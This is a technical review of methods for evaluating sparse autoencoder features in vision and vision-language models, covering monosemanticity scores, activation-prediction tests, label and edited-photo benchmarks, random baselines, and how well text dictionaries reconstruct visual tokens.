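The monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* doesn't use names at all. Its premise is that the images that activate a feature should look alike if the feature stands for one concept. To measure how alike they are, Pach and colleagues use a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine between its vectors for images n and m. For feature k, they rescale the activations so that the lowest value over all images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With $a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image n, the score is

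$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

This is the average similarity over all pairs of images, and a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly.

Suppose a feature fires fully on 10 of 1,000 images and not at all on the others. If all ten show mobile phones and each pair has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If five show phones and five show rulers, 20 of the 45 pairs show the same object and still have a similarity of 0.9. If the other 25 pairs have a similarity of 0.1, the score falls to 0.46.

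The paper first printed a different formula, which divides by the number of all image pairs instead of their total weight:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}$$

Under this formula, the phone feature scores 90 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 999), or about 0.00008, because nearly all pairs have a weight of zero. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00, which the formula could produce only if a feature fired fully on every image and DINOv2 gave all the images identical embeddings. They must have computed the weighted mean instead. They later corrected the formula, but other researchers have copied the early version.

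To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues asked 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units, some from SAEs and some from CLIP itself, and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question. The majority answer matched the score 79.0% of the time according to the paper's main text, but the more detailed results in its appendix average 82%.

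Agreement rose with the difference between the two scores, from 56% for differences below 0.1 to 71% for differences between 0.2 and 0.3 and at least 93% above 0.5. The questions covered all these ranges about equally, but large differences are rare in practice. In a typical dictionary from the study, two randomly chosen features differ by a little under 0.2 on average, so the score would agree with people on perhaps two thirds of such pairs. The question was about visual similarity, which is what the score measures. A feature for the color red would fire on tomatoes, fire engines and stop signs, and would score poorly despite having a single meaning.

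### Best features and typical ones

In the paper's best-known comparison, the best of CLIP's own units scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. With the largest dictionaries, which have 64 features for each number in the vector, the best score was always 1.00.

Such a maximum is a poor guide to typical features. At CLIP's last layer, the average score was between 0.12 and 0.23, and only 0.13 for the largest dictionaries. A feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a feature. The lowest scores also became more extreme, falling from 0.01 in the smallest BatchTopK dictionary to −0.10 in the largest. We would expect this if many features in large dictionaries fire on very few images, which makes their scores noisy.

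The average coherence score fell from 0.37 with one active feature per image to 0.16 with 20 and 0.07 with 50. Reconstructions improve as more features are active, so dictionaries that reconstruct the vector more accurately have less coherent features by this measure.

CLIP's own units score 0.01 partly because of the rescaling. An SAE feature is zero on most images, but a raw unit takes positive and negative values, and rescaling puts its ordinary values near the middle of the range. Suppose a raw unit's rescaled value is 1 on the ten phone pictures and 0.5 on the other 990 images, which have an average similarity of 0.0135 with one another and with the phone pictures. The weighted mean is then 0.0138, although the unit's ten strongest images are as similar to one another as those of the SAE feature. If we set all values below 0.75 to zero, the unit scores 0.9.

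The results fit this explanation. CLIP's own units had an average score of 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, as expected if each score were just the average similarity of random image pairs. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, CLIP's own units averaged 0.48 and SAE features at the last layer averaged 0.54 to 0.62. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing the average similarity of random pairs, and a fair comparison of SAE features with raw units would first have to apply a threshold to the raw units.

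### Predicting activations from the name

A stricter test is whether someone who knows only the name can predict when the feature fires. Bouzid and colleagues used this test for radiology reports, where the examples were text. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to patch tokens by describing the images in words.

One test of a feature's meaning starts with the ten images that have the highest average activation, each divided into a 4×4 grid. LLaVA-1.5 describes the textures, shapes and colors in each square. A Gemma language model then receives the captions for five of the images, with the feature's activation on each square as a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence explanation. The same model uses this explanation and the captions for ten new images to predict the activation on all 160 squares. Five of the new images activate the feature strongly, and five are chosen at random.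 The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Gemma wrote that one feature of a dictionary trained on bird photographs responds to green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. Its predictions for this feature had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. The average over the 100 features in this test was 0.354. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the squares, the average fell to −0.014, so the predictions depend on the captions' content. This control doesn't show how much they depend on the explanation, which one could measure by leaving the captions in place and swapping in another feature's explanation.

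The comparison with people is encouraging but very small. Participants described two features, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted their activations on 20 images. Chiaburu and colleagues left out six images on which the feature was inactive. Among the other 14, Gemma tended to predict well on the images where people did, with a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Two features are too few to tell whether people find high-scoring features the easiest to understand, which we would want to know before ranking a dictionary by this score.

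The captions also limit what the score can detect. For an encoder with 14-pixel patches, each square covers 16 patches, so a feature active on only one of them has its activation divided by 16 when averaged over the square. The caption could also omit a contact shadow under a mug. As Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, a low score can come from the captioner, the language model or the feature.

### When the measures disagree

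Chiaburu and colleagues computed this score and six other measures for 27 dictionaries, one for each combination of three kinds of SAE, three image encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, a vision transformer), and three datasets of photographs. The three kinds of SAE were ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit, which picks the direction that fits the vector best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this 100 times. Every dictionary has 12,288 features. The table averages the results over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

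| | ReLU | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per patch token | about 6,150 | about 2,400 | 100 |
| FVU | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Prediction score, average | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Prediction score, range | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Monosemanticity score, early formula | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.006 |

All three have a low FVU, but their prediction scores differ greatly. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and each pair involved sparsity, the overlap between directions, or how close the directions are to real patch tokens. In two of those pairs, the correlation had the opposite sign from what Chiaburu and colleagues had expected. For example, sparser dictionaries contained more nearly identical directions.

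They conclude that no single measure is enough to verify interpretability. That is probably right, but their experiment supports it less strongly than one would expect from the number of dictionaries. Most of the dictionaries are not usefully sparse, because they have more active features than a patch token has numbers (384 or 768). Their low FVU is therefore as uninformative as it was for Zaigrajew and colleagues' dictionaries.

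The ReLU dictionaries may even have kept their random starting directions. Chiaburu and colleagues report that the largest cosine between any two directions in a dictionary is 0.2111 in all six ReLU dictionaries for SigLIP and ViT, and 0.3146 in all three for DINOv2, whose vectors are shorter. Directions learned from different encoders and photographs would be very unlikely to give the same largest cosine to four digits. Random directions in spaces of these sizes would give about 0.21 and 0.29. If the directions did stay random, the ReLU scores show that a dictionary can have easily predicted features without learning any directions. On bird photographs encoded by DINOv2, the ReLU dictionary scored 0.349, almost the same as matching pursuit at 0.348.

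The monosemanticity scores also mostly reflect how often features fire. The method section gives the early formula, which multiplies the weighted mean by the average weight of a pair. For a feature that fires fully on a share p of the images, that average is roughly p². In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the ReLU dictionary, which has the most active features, scores highest, and matching pursuit, which has the fewest, scores lowest. Chiaburu and colleagues contrast their scores with the much higher ones from Pach and colleagues, and note that their own SAEs work on patch tokens, but the formula probably accounts for most of the gap. For the same reason, the weak correlation between the monosemanticity score and the prediction score is little evidence about the corrected version.

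The datasets are also small. The bird collection has 5,794 photographs, another has 4,572, and the third is a subset of ImageNet with about 200 pictures in each of 100 classes. Most of the pictures show a single object, so the results may not carry over to crowded scenes.

### Labels and edited photographs

Klotz and colleagues tested features against human labels instead of written names. They used two image collections, CUB, which has bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as bill color, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for the features whose firing pattern across the images best matched it, as measured by the F1 score.

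One concept may be split over several features, so they also built groups of up to three features. Suppose 20 of 100 photographs contain an umbrella. Feature A fires on 12 of these and on nothing else, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Feature B fires on six of the remaining eight and on two photographs without an umbrella. If we count the umbrella as present whenever A or B fires, F1 rises to 0.90. The method adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that best covers the photographs of the concept that the group still misses, and stops when F1 no longer improves. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features.

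Joining features with "or" works when the SAE has split a concept into varieties, such as open and closed umbrellas, but not for the striped belly that Klotz and colleagues use to motivate the groups. In that example, one feature responds to stripes and another to the belly. A striped belly requires both features, but a group joined by "or" would also fire on every plain belly and every striped wing.

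A match can also be a coincidence of the photographs. If umbrellas mostly appear in rain, a feature for wet streets will match the umbrella label quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in a single respect. In 2,933 pairs a bird's attribute changes, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and in 2,534 pairs one kind of object disappears from a scene. For each pair, let $\delta_{add}$ be 1 if the features matched to the added attribute switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 if nothing changes. Define $\delta_{rem}$ in the same way for the removed attribute. The score is then

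$$\overline{\delta_{add}} - \overline{\delta_{rem}}$$

where the bars stand for averages over all pairs. If the "spotted" features switched on in 60% of the pairs and the "plain" features switched off in 40%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score would be 1.0. For the everyday scenes, only the second term applies. A feature for wet streets would not respond when the umbrella vanishes, so it would add nothing.

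The edits are imperfect. Human reviewers rejected 36% of the edited everyday scenes that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They checked every everyday scene that Klotz and colleagues kept, but only the bird pictures that the automatic check had flagged as doubtful. A later sample suggests that about one in ten of the unchecked bird pairs is faulty.

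Klotz and colleagues then ran several measures on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. On the edited photographs, the untrained SAE and the random activations scored close to zero, far below the trained SAEs. Their match with labels was also clearly worse. But their monosemanticity scores, averaged over all features, were almost the same as those of the trained SAEs. This is unsurprising for the bird photographs, because any two pictures of birds are fairly similar and even random activations will select similar images, but it was also true for the everyday scenes. The untrained SAE even scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of whether images keep the same nearest neighbors in the SAE's activations as in the original vectors.

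Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but did worse on the edited photographs. For TopK SAEs trained on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes, the score on edited photographs generally declined beyond about 1,000 features, although Matryoshka SAEs peaked at 2,048. A likely reason is that a larger dictionary has more features that fit the labels by chance. Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's matching score to correct for chance, but this doesn't remove coincidences that come from the photographs, like umbrellas and rain.

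They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. It isn't clear how this applies to vision-language models, since Zhang and colleagues named features from a dictionary of 131,072, while the largest in this study had 4,096. The study also used only CLS tokens, which LLaVA-1.5 discards. Every SAE performed well below a simple classifier trained on the original vectors with the labels, so the vectors contain information about the labelled concepts that no small group of features isolates.

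### Partly random dictionaries

An untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used harder baselines, in which most of the SAE is trained but one part stays random. It tested them on language models and artificial data, not on images.

They made three versions. The first keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values, so training can change when each feature fires but not its direction. The second keeps the SAE's encoder weights random, which largely fixes when each feature fires, and trains the thresholds and the decoder. The third trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

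On the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs with 73,728 features. The baselines left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how well descriptions predict activations, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using features to edit specific facts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

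The result is less damaging to SAEs than it may sound, because a description covers when a feature fires, and the SAE's encoder can still learn this freely when the decoder is fixed. The third version is also far from random, since its decoder directions can move substantially towards meaningful ones. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The experiment does show that a feature can have an accurate name even though its decoder direction poorly matches anything in the model. This matters for vision-language models, because the decoder direction determines what the feature contributes to the reconstruction and what happens when someone adds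 it to a visual token.

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether SAEs find the correct directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, added up about 20 at a time, and trained SAEs on the sums with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Only the TopK SAE found nearly all of them.

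They then made some directions much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. All four kinds of SAE had an FVU of 0.29, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. In this set-up, the most common 9% of directions supply about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reach a fairly low error while missing almost all the rare ones. Vision encoders have many more dimensions, so their directions interfere less and the recovery rates could be quite different. But even there, we couldn't tell from the FVU whether an SAE had missed the rare directions.

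### Does retraining produce the same features?

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from different random starting weights. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that in joint image-text spaces, heavily used features mostly reappear, but rare ones often don't. For language models, Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, among others, who found that SAEs are very sensitive to their starting weights.

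The artificial data suggest that rare features are unstable because they contribute so little to the total error that many different sets of directions reconstruct the data about equally well. The random start decides which set the SAE learns. One run may therefore learn a correctly named yak feature that predicts which new pictures show yaks, while another divides the same animals among features for horns, long hair and mountain pastures. Both dictionaries would describe the pictures correctly, but we couldn't use either to argue that the encoder itself has a separate direction for yaks.

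Comparing features across training runs works only if the runs start from different weights. The nine ReLU dictionaries in Chiaburu and colleagues' study would look perfectly stable for each vector size if they had all kept the same random directions. A feature that reappears in every run isn't necessarily meaningful, because a regularity in the training images, such as a watermark on a studio background, would also produce a feature in every run.

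### Are neurons clear enough already?

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons already have one main function, which would reduce the need for SAEs. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If so, even a neuron with several meanings might be readable in context.

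Both concern language models, and the evidence on images is limited. Raters in the study by Rajaram and colleagues could interpret a vision-language model's neurons nearly as often as its SAE features. Pach and colleagues found low monosemanticity scores for CLIP's own units, which seems to conflict with this result, but those units are single numbers from the residual stream or the final image vector, which Cammarata's argument doesn't cover. The score also places a unit's positive and negative activations on one scale from 0 to 1. A fair test would take neurons from CLIP's feed-forward layers, separate their positive and negative activations, apply a threshold, and compare them with SAE features on labelled and edited photographs.

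The adapter of LLaVA-1.5 has neurons of this kind too. Its hidden layer contains 4,096 units, each followed by a GELU. If $g_k$ is the activation of unit k and $w_k$ the corresponding column of $W_2$, the visual token is exactly

$$p = b_2 + \sum_{k=1}^{4096} g_k\, w_k$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but is exact. If only a few of these units were strongly active on each token and most had a clear meaning, there would be little reason to train an SAE on the adapter's output. If hundreds are active at once, an SAE could still give a shorter description, but it would leave part of the token unexplained.

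## Can features learned from text describe what the adapter passes on?

The features in a dictionary learned from text already have names. If such a dictionary can reconstruct visual tokens from a few features whose names fit the picture, the adapter must have mapped the image to directions that the language model already used for words.

### A model built for the test

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a vision-language model for this purpose. They used a single matrix to connect CLIP ViT-L/14 to Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of a small open language model with 26 layers. With both models frozen, they trained the matrix first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instructions with answers. The matrix has about 2.4 million weights and turns each of 256 patch tokens into a visual token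 of 2,304 numbers.

Because the language model stays unchanged, SAEs already trained on it can still be used. Venhoff and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the text activations of Gemma 2, with at least one for every layer. Gemma Scope covers early layers, where an older method, the logit lens, is uninformative. The logit lens multiplies a hidden vector by the model's output matrix to see which words it makes most likely, which only works in late layers, where the vectors already resemble next-word predictions. The Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B rather than the chat version, but that mismatch affects text and images alike.

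The resulting model can answer questions about pictures, though not very well. It scored 39.6 on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, it was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 has a larger language model and trains it along with the adapter, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of freezing the language model alone.

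Venhoff and colleagues computed three measures at each layer. With $v_i^l$ for visual token i at layer l, N for the number of visual tokens, $f_l$ for the dictionary's activations and d for its size, the reconstruction error and the density are

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|v_i^l - \hat{v}_i^l\big\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad S_l = \frac{1}{d\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f_l(v_i^l)\big\|_0$$

The density is the share of the dictionary's features active on an average token. A low error means little if the density is high.

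To test the feature descriptions, Venhoff and colleagues took the three features with the strongest activations on any visual token, for each image and layer. GPT-4o then judged whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the image. The matching rate is the share of images for which at least one did.

Before choosing the three, they removed every feature active on more than 5% of their images or on more than 0.5% of the text originally used to describe the features. Features that are active almost everywhere usually have no clear meaning, but the filter also removes some good ones. For example, people appear in far more than 5% of everyday photographs, so the filter would remove a feature that responded correctly to every person.

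As a baseline, they turned each example into plain text by writing out the answer, which contains the relevant visual information, followed by the question. They ran this text through Gemma without an image. If visual tokens behave like text, their curves should meet the baseline curves.

The error and the density on visual tokens started high and fell, while the matching rate rose steeply, and all three settled at around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens reach the language model's feature space only in its middle-to-late layers, and that the encoder's output fits the early layers poorly. So text features describe the adapter's output badly.

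The names begin to fit at layer 18, which may also be too late to matter. Rajaram and colleagues found that a LLaVA-NeXT model barely needed its visual tokens after layer 12 of 32. If Gemma is similar, by layer 18 it has already copied most of the visual information it uses into the text positions.

Text features may fit visual tokens poorly in early layers because of how language models process text. A language model's early layers probably hold mostly information about which word piece is at each position, and later layers combine word pieces into concepts. A text dictionary for layer 2 would then consist largely of features for particular word pieces, which don't correspond to image patches. In that case, late convergence would reflect where the language model forms concepts as much as it reflects the visual tokens.

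### Gemma converges and Llama doesn't

The late convergence doesn't occur in every model, even among models built in the same way. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the experiment with three language models and three image encoders, again training a linear adapter between frozen networks. The encoders were CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. With the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, visual tokens again came to resemble text only in the late layers. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they never did. The error and the density stayed high throughout the network, and the matching rate stayed low.

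Yet the Llama model could use the images. With DINOv2 as the encoder, it scored 41.0 on GQA, against 43.5 for the small Gemma model, and its F1 score on POPE was 78.5, against 72.5. A language model can therefore answer questions from visual tokens that don't become recognizable to a text dictionary at any layer. This is strong evidence that the part a text dictionary misses is not simply noise.

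Kravets and colleagues infer that Llama's representation space is harder for an adapter to reach without guidance. They may be right, but the measures could cause part of the difference, because two of them depend on vector length.

### Long vectors

If we multiply a vector by ten and its reconstruction keeps the same relative error, the squared error grows a hundredfold. The density can also grow, because Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, which activates a feature only if its input exceeds a learned threshold. Suppose a feature's threshold is 5 and a visual token gives it an input of 2, so the feature stays off. If the token's vector were ten times as long, the input would be about 20 and the feature would switch on, even though the vector's direction hadn't changed.

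A vector's length hardly affects how the language model processes it, because the model rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward step. A visual token that points in the right direction but is forty times too long is therefore processed normally by the first layer, even though it is far outside the SAE's usual range of inputs.

Differences of this size are common. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured an average length of 40 for LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens as they leave the adapter, and 1.08 for its word vectors. If the relative errors were equal, the squared error on a typical visual token would be about 1,400 times that on a typical word vector. The lengths were 57 and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-VL, and 4.8 and 0.85 in Kimi-VL, whose adapter compresses the vectors more. None of the models they measured uses Gemma, but Krojer and colleagues also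 found that visual tokens were longer than text tokens in all their models, especially in Llama 3 8B. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024), which studied frozen language models, found that the visual tokens grew longer as the adapter trained.

Length could also delay real changes of direction. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and because of the rescaling, the size of the update doesn't depend on how long the vector already is. If the vector h receives an update of length C at an angle φ to it, it turns by an angle θ given by

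$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\varphi}{\|h\| + C\cos\varphi}$$

An update of length 10 at a right angle to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector's length is 10, but by less than 6 degrees if its length is 100. Li and colleagues found that visual tokens changed direction more slowly than text tokens in every model they examined, and that the difference was smaller where the two were closer in length. So the convergence near layer 18 might mean that the language model translates the image step by step, or that long vectors need many layers to turn.

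The rising matching rate is harder to explain by length alone, since it depends on whether the names fit. It is the best evidence that something about the content of Gemma's visual tokens changes. The fraction of variance unexplained, or the cosine between each token and its reconstruction, would have been more informative than the other two measures. One could also shrink the visual tokens to the length of text tokens before applying the dictionary. If the early layers then looked much better, we would know that the tokens' directions were already reasonable there.

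### Training the adapter to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues also made visual tokens readable on purpose. Their method, VISTA, adds the text dictionary's reconstruction error to the usual loss for predicting the next word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(v^l) - v^l\big\|_2^2$$

M is the set of layers where the penalty applies, and the error is averaged over the visual tokens. The language model, the image encoder and the dictionaries are frozen, so training changes only the adapter. It is trained to produce visual tokens that help predict the answer and that the text dictionaries can reconstruct.

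Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers after trying several sets with DINOv2 and the small Gemma model. Constraining more layers improved the matching rate up to a point, but constraining all 26 lowered it again in the last few layers. Five layers gave benchmark results closest to those of the ordinary adapter, and they kept that setting for the other models without repeating the search.

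With the penalty, visual tokens matched text in error and density from the first layer onward, in both Llama and Gemma. This is largely expected, since the penalty is the error measure itself. The matching rate is a more independent measure, because the training loss includes no names. For DINOv2 with the small Gemma model, the average rate across layers roughly tripled, and Llama reached similar levels.

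The improvement also carried over to images unlike the photographs that made up most of the adapters' training data. On 500 sketches, paintings, infographics and other images, the matching rate was 0.58, compared with 0.63 on images like those in training. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, roughly 70 were active per visual token on these pictures (a density of 0.0042), compared with roughly 80 per text token (0.0048).

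The effect on accuracy depended on the language model. The table gives GQA scores and POPE F1 scores, first without VISTA's penalty and then with it.

| Language model | Encoder | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | I-JEPA | 40.5 → 39.2 | 76.4 → 69.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 |
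| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | I-JEPA | 44.9 → 42.4 | 78.5 → 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | I-JEPA | 39.6 → 44.5 | 77.6 → 78.0 |

Llama improved with every encoder, by more than ten points on GQA in the best case. Both Gemma models lost accuracy with CLIP. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as a helpful constraint in some larger models, while a small model has too little capacity to satisfy it without losing accuracy. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma doesn't fit this explanation well, since with CLIP it lost more on GQA than the smaller Gemma did.

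I suspect that length plays a part here too.

The penalty is a plain squared error, so an adapter can lower it by producing shorter visual token vectors. When Li and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens the same length as its word vectors, the model improved on image benchmarks and on a text-only one. The change in length could also explain some of Llama's gain, and comparing VISTA with an adapter that only corrects the length would show how much.

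VISTA shows that a readable adapter can exist but reveals little about what an ordinary adapter passes on. Gröger and colleagues found that adapters with very different weights can work equally well, so a given language model can use many different encodings of the same photograph. VISTA's adapter uses one that suits the dictionary. The ordinary Llama adapter may carry the same content in directions that the dictionary lacks, or it may carry different content. Training a replacement adapter can't show someone auditing an existing model which of these is true.

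The scores put a rough limit on what the penalty excludes. With DINOv2 and the larger Gemma, the penalty barely changed accuracy on these two tests, so most of what the tests require can pass through visual tokens that a text dictionary rebuilds fairly well. But all nine models score well below LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, and neither test covers details such as the exact shade of a wall or the angle of a shadow.

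### One fitting name out of three

The matching rate is a lenient measure, so a rate of 0.63 does not mean that text features explain 63% of the image. With 256 visual tokens and about 70 active features on each, one layer has roughly 18,000 activations per image. The judge receives the names of three features and needs to accept only one of them.

Some names will fit by luck. If a randomly chosen name fits a randomly chosen picture with probability q, at least one of three independent names fits with probability

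$$1-(1-q)^3$$

This is 27% for q = 0.1 and 49% for q = 0.2. A rate of 0.63 corresponds to q = 0.28. Names like "buildings and structures" or "people and their activities" could easily fit more than a quarter of everyday photographs. Bouzid and colleagues found that automatic descriptions tend to be too general.

The frequency filters help limit chance matches. If a feature is active on at most 5% of images and its name is equally specific, the name should fit a random image no more than about 5% of the time, and at least one of three such names would match by chance at most 14% of the time. This doesn't hold if a rare feature has a broad name. Kravets and colleagues don't mention the filters when they describe their version of the measure. If they didn't use them, the chance rate could be considerably higher.

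A simple control would be to give the judge the three names from one image together with a different image. The difference between the two rates would show how specific the names are to their own image. VISTA's threefold increase over the ordinary adapter is probably not all luck, since both adapters were tested with the same judge and the same kind of images. But the penalty could also shift the strongest activations toward features with broader names, and only the control would reveal that.

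Even a perfect matching rate would not show how much the dictionary explains. That requires the fraction of variance unexplained, which can't be calculated from the squared errors alone. On the unfamiliar pictures, VISTA's visual tokens had an average squared error of 6.5, against 6.9 for text. Suppose text tokens lie at an average squared distance of 70 from their mean. The dictionary then misses about 10% of their variance. If visual tokens are more alike, with an average squared distance of only 13 from their own mean, the dictionary misses half of the variation among patches.

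### Reading a single patch

The matching rate doesn't measure where a feature is active, so Kravets and colleagues tested location separately. They used 380 photographs from COCO, in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. For each layer, they took the three strongest features and kept those whose names referred to an object in the picture. They checked whether the visual token with the strongest activation lay inside that object's box.

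| Encoder | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

With DINOv2, a feature named "cat" is usually strongest on a patch in or near the cat, but with CLIP and the small Gemma model it is usually strongest somewhere else. If a box covers a fifth of the picture, a token picked at random will fall inside it 20% of the time, so CLIP's score of 0.201 may be no better than chance. The high scores are also less precise than they look, because a box around a cat contains some of the sofa too.

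Kravets and colleagues explain the gap by the encoders' training, which rewards local detail in DINOv2's patch tokens but not in CLIP's. However, the same frozen CLIP encoder scored 0.642 with the larger Gemma. The patch tokens were identical, so they must have contained the location information. The adapter and language model determined how much of it showed up in the strongest features. LLaVA-1.5 also answers questions about left and right almost perfectly from CLIP's patch tokens.

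Another possible explanation is the high-norm outlier tokens that Ro and colleagues linked to CLIP's global features. Their long vectors produce very strong activations, so picking the strongest activation in the image would favor them. Consistent with this, only about five different tokens supplied an image's strongest activations across all layers with CLIP, compared with about nine for DINOv2. But DINOv2 also has outlier tokens and still scored above 0.9, so they can't be the whole explanation. Excluding the tokens with the longest vectors and measuring again would test their effect.

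Either way, the name "cat" on a patch in a CLIP-based model is evidence that the picture contains a cat, but only weak evidence that this patch shows it. In the example of the mug and the plate, a text feature for "mug" on the right half of the grid would not establish that the mug is on the right. VISTA's edits to single objects also worked far better with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

### When the language model is trained too

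Most vision-language models in use don't keep the language model frozen. If a text dictionary has a large error on the visual tokens in such a model, the tokens may be unlike text, or training may have changed the directions that the language model uses for text. Measuring the dictionary's error on ordinary text in the same model can separate these explanations, because only the second would raise it. Lou and colleagues' results with Mistral suggest that such changes can be small.

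Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied the changes feature by feature. They started from text dictionaries for three language models and continued training them on the activations of vision-language models built from these (LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5). For each feature they compared the decoder direction before and after:

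$$c_k = \cos\big(d_k^{\text{text}},\, d_k^{\text{adapted}}\big)$$

Batra and colleagues did this with the loss computed on text tokens only, visual tokens only, or both. The dictionaries trained on text tokens only stayed closest to the originals. Those trained to reconstruct visual tokens rotated more, especially in the early layers, which Batra and colleagues attribute to the gap between the adapter's output and the language model's own directions. So the mismatch in early layers isn't limited to frozen language models.

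They count a feature as changed by multimodal training if it is active on image inputs and its $c_k$ is in the lowest quarter. Between 5 and 20% of features qualify, depending on the model. Since the lowest quarter always contains a quarter of the features, these shares don't measure how much the language model changed. A feature's direction may also have moved because the new training data consisted of short questions about photographs, unlike the text used to train the original dictionary. Continuing to train the dictionary on the original language model with the same questions would give the right comparison.

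Other models seem to recognize what is in a picture much earlier than layer 18 of 26. In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues tested 14 vision-language models on facts about things the models had correctly identified in a photograph. They asked the underlying language models the same questions with the name written out. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly from images, while its language model answered 30% correctly from text. For Gemma 3 12B, which learned from images and text together, both figures were 40%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they were 28% and 30%.

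Timing explains much of this. A language model retrieves facts about a name in its early feed-forward layers. In three LLaVA-style models, simple classifiers could reliably identify the pictured thing only from the middle-to-late layers, after that step. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they could do so from the early layers on. To test this explanation, Venhoff and colleagues copied the early feed-forward outputs for the written name from the language model into the LLaVA-style models. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

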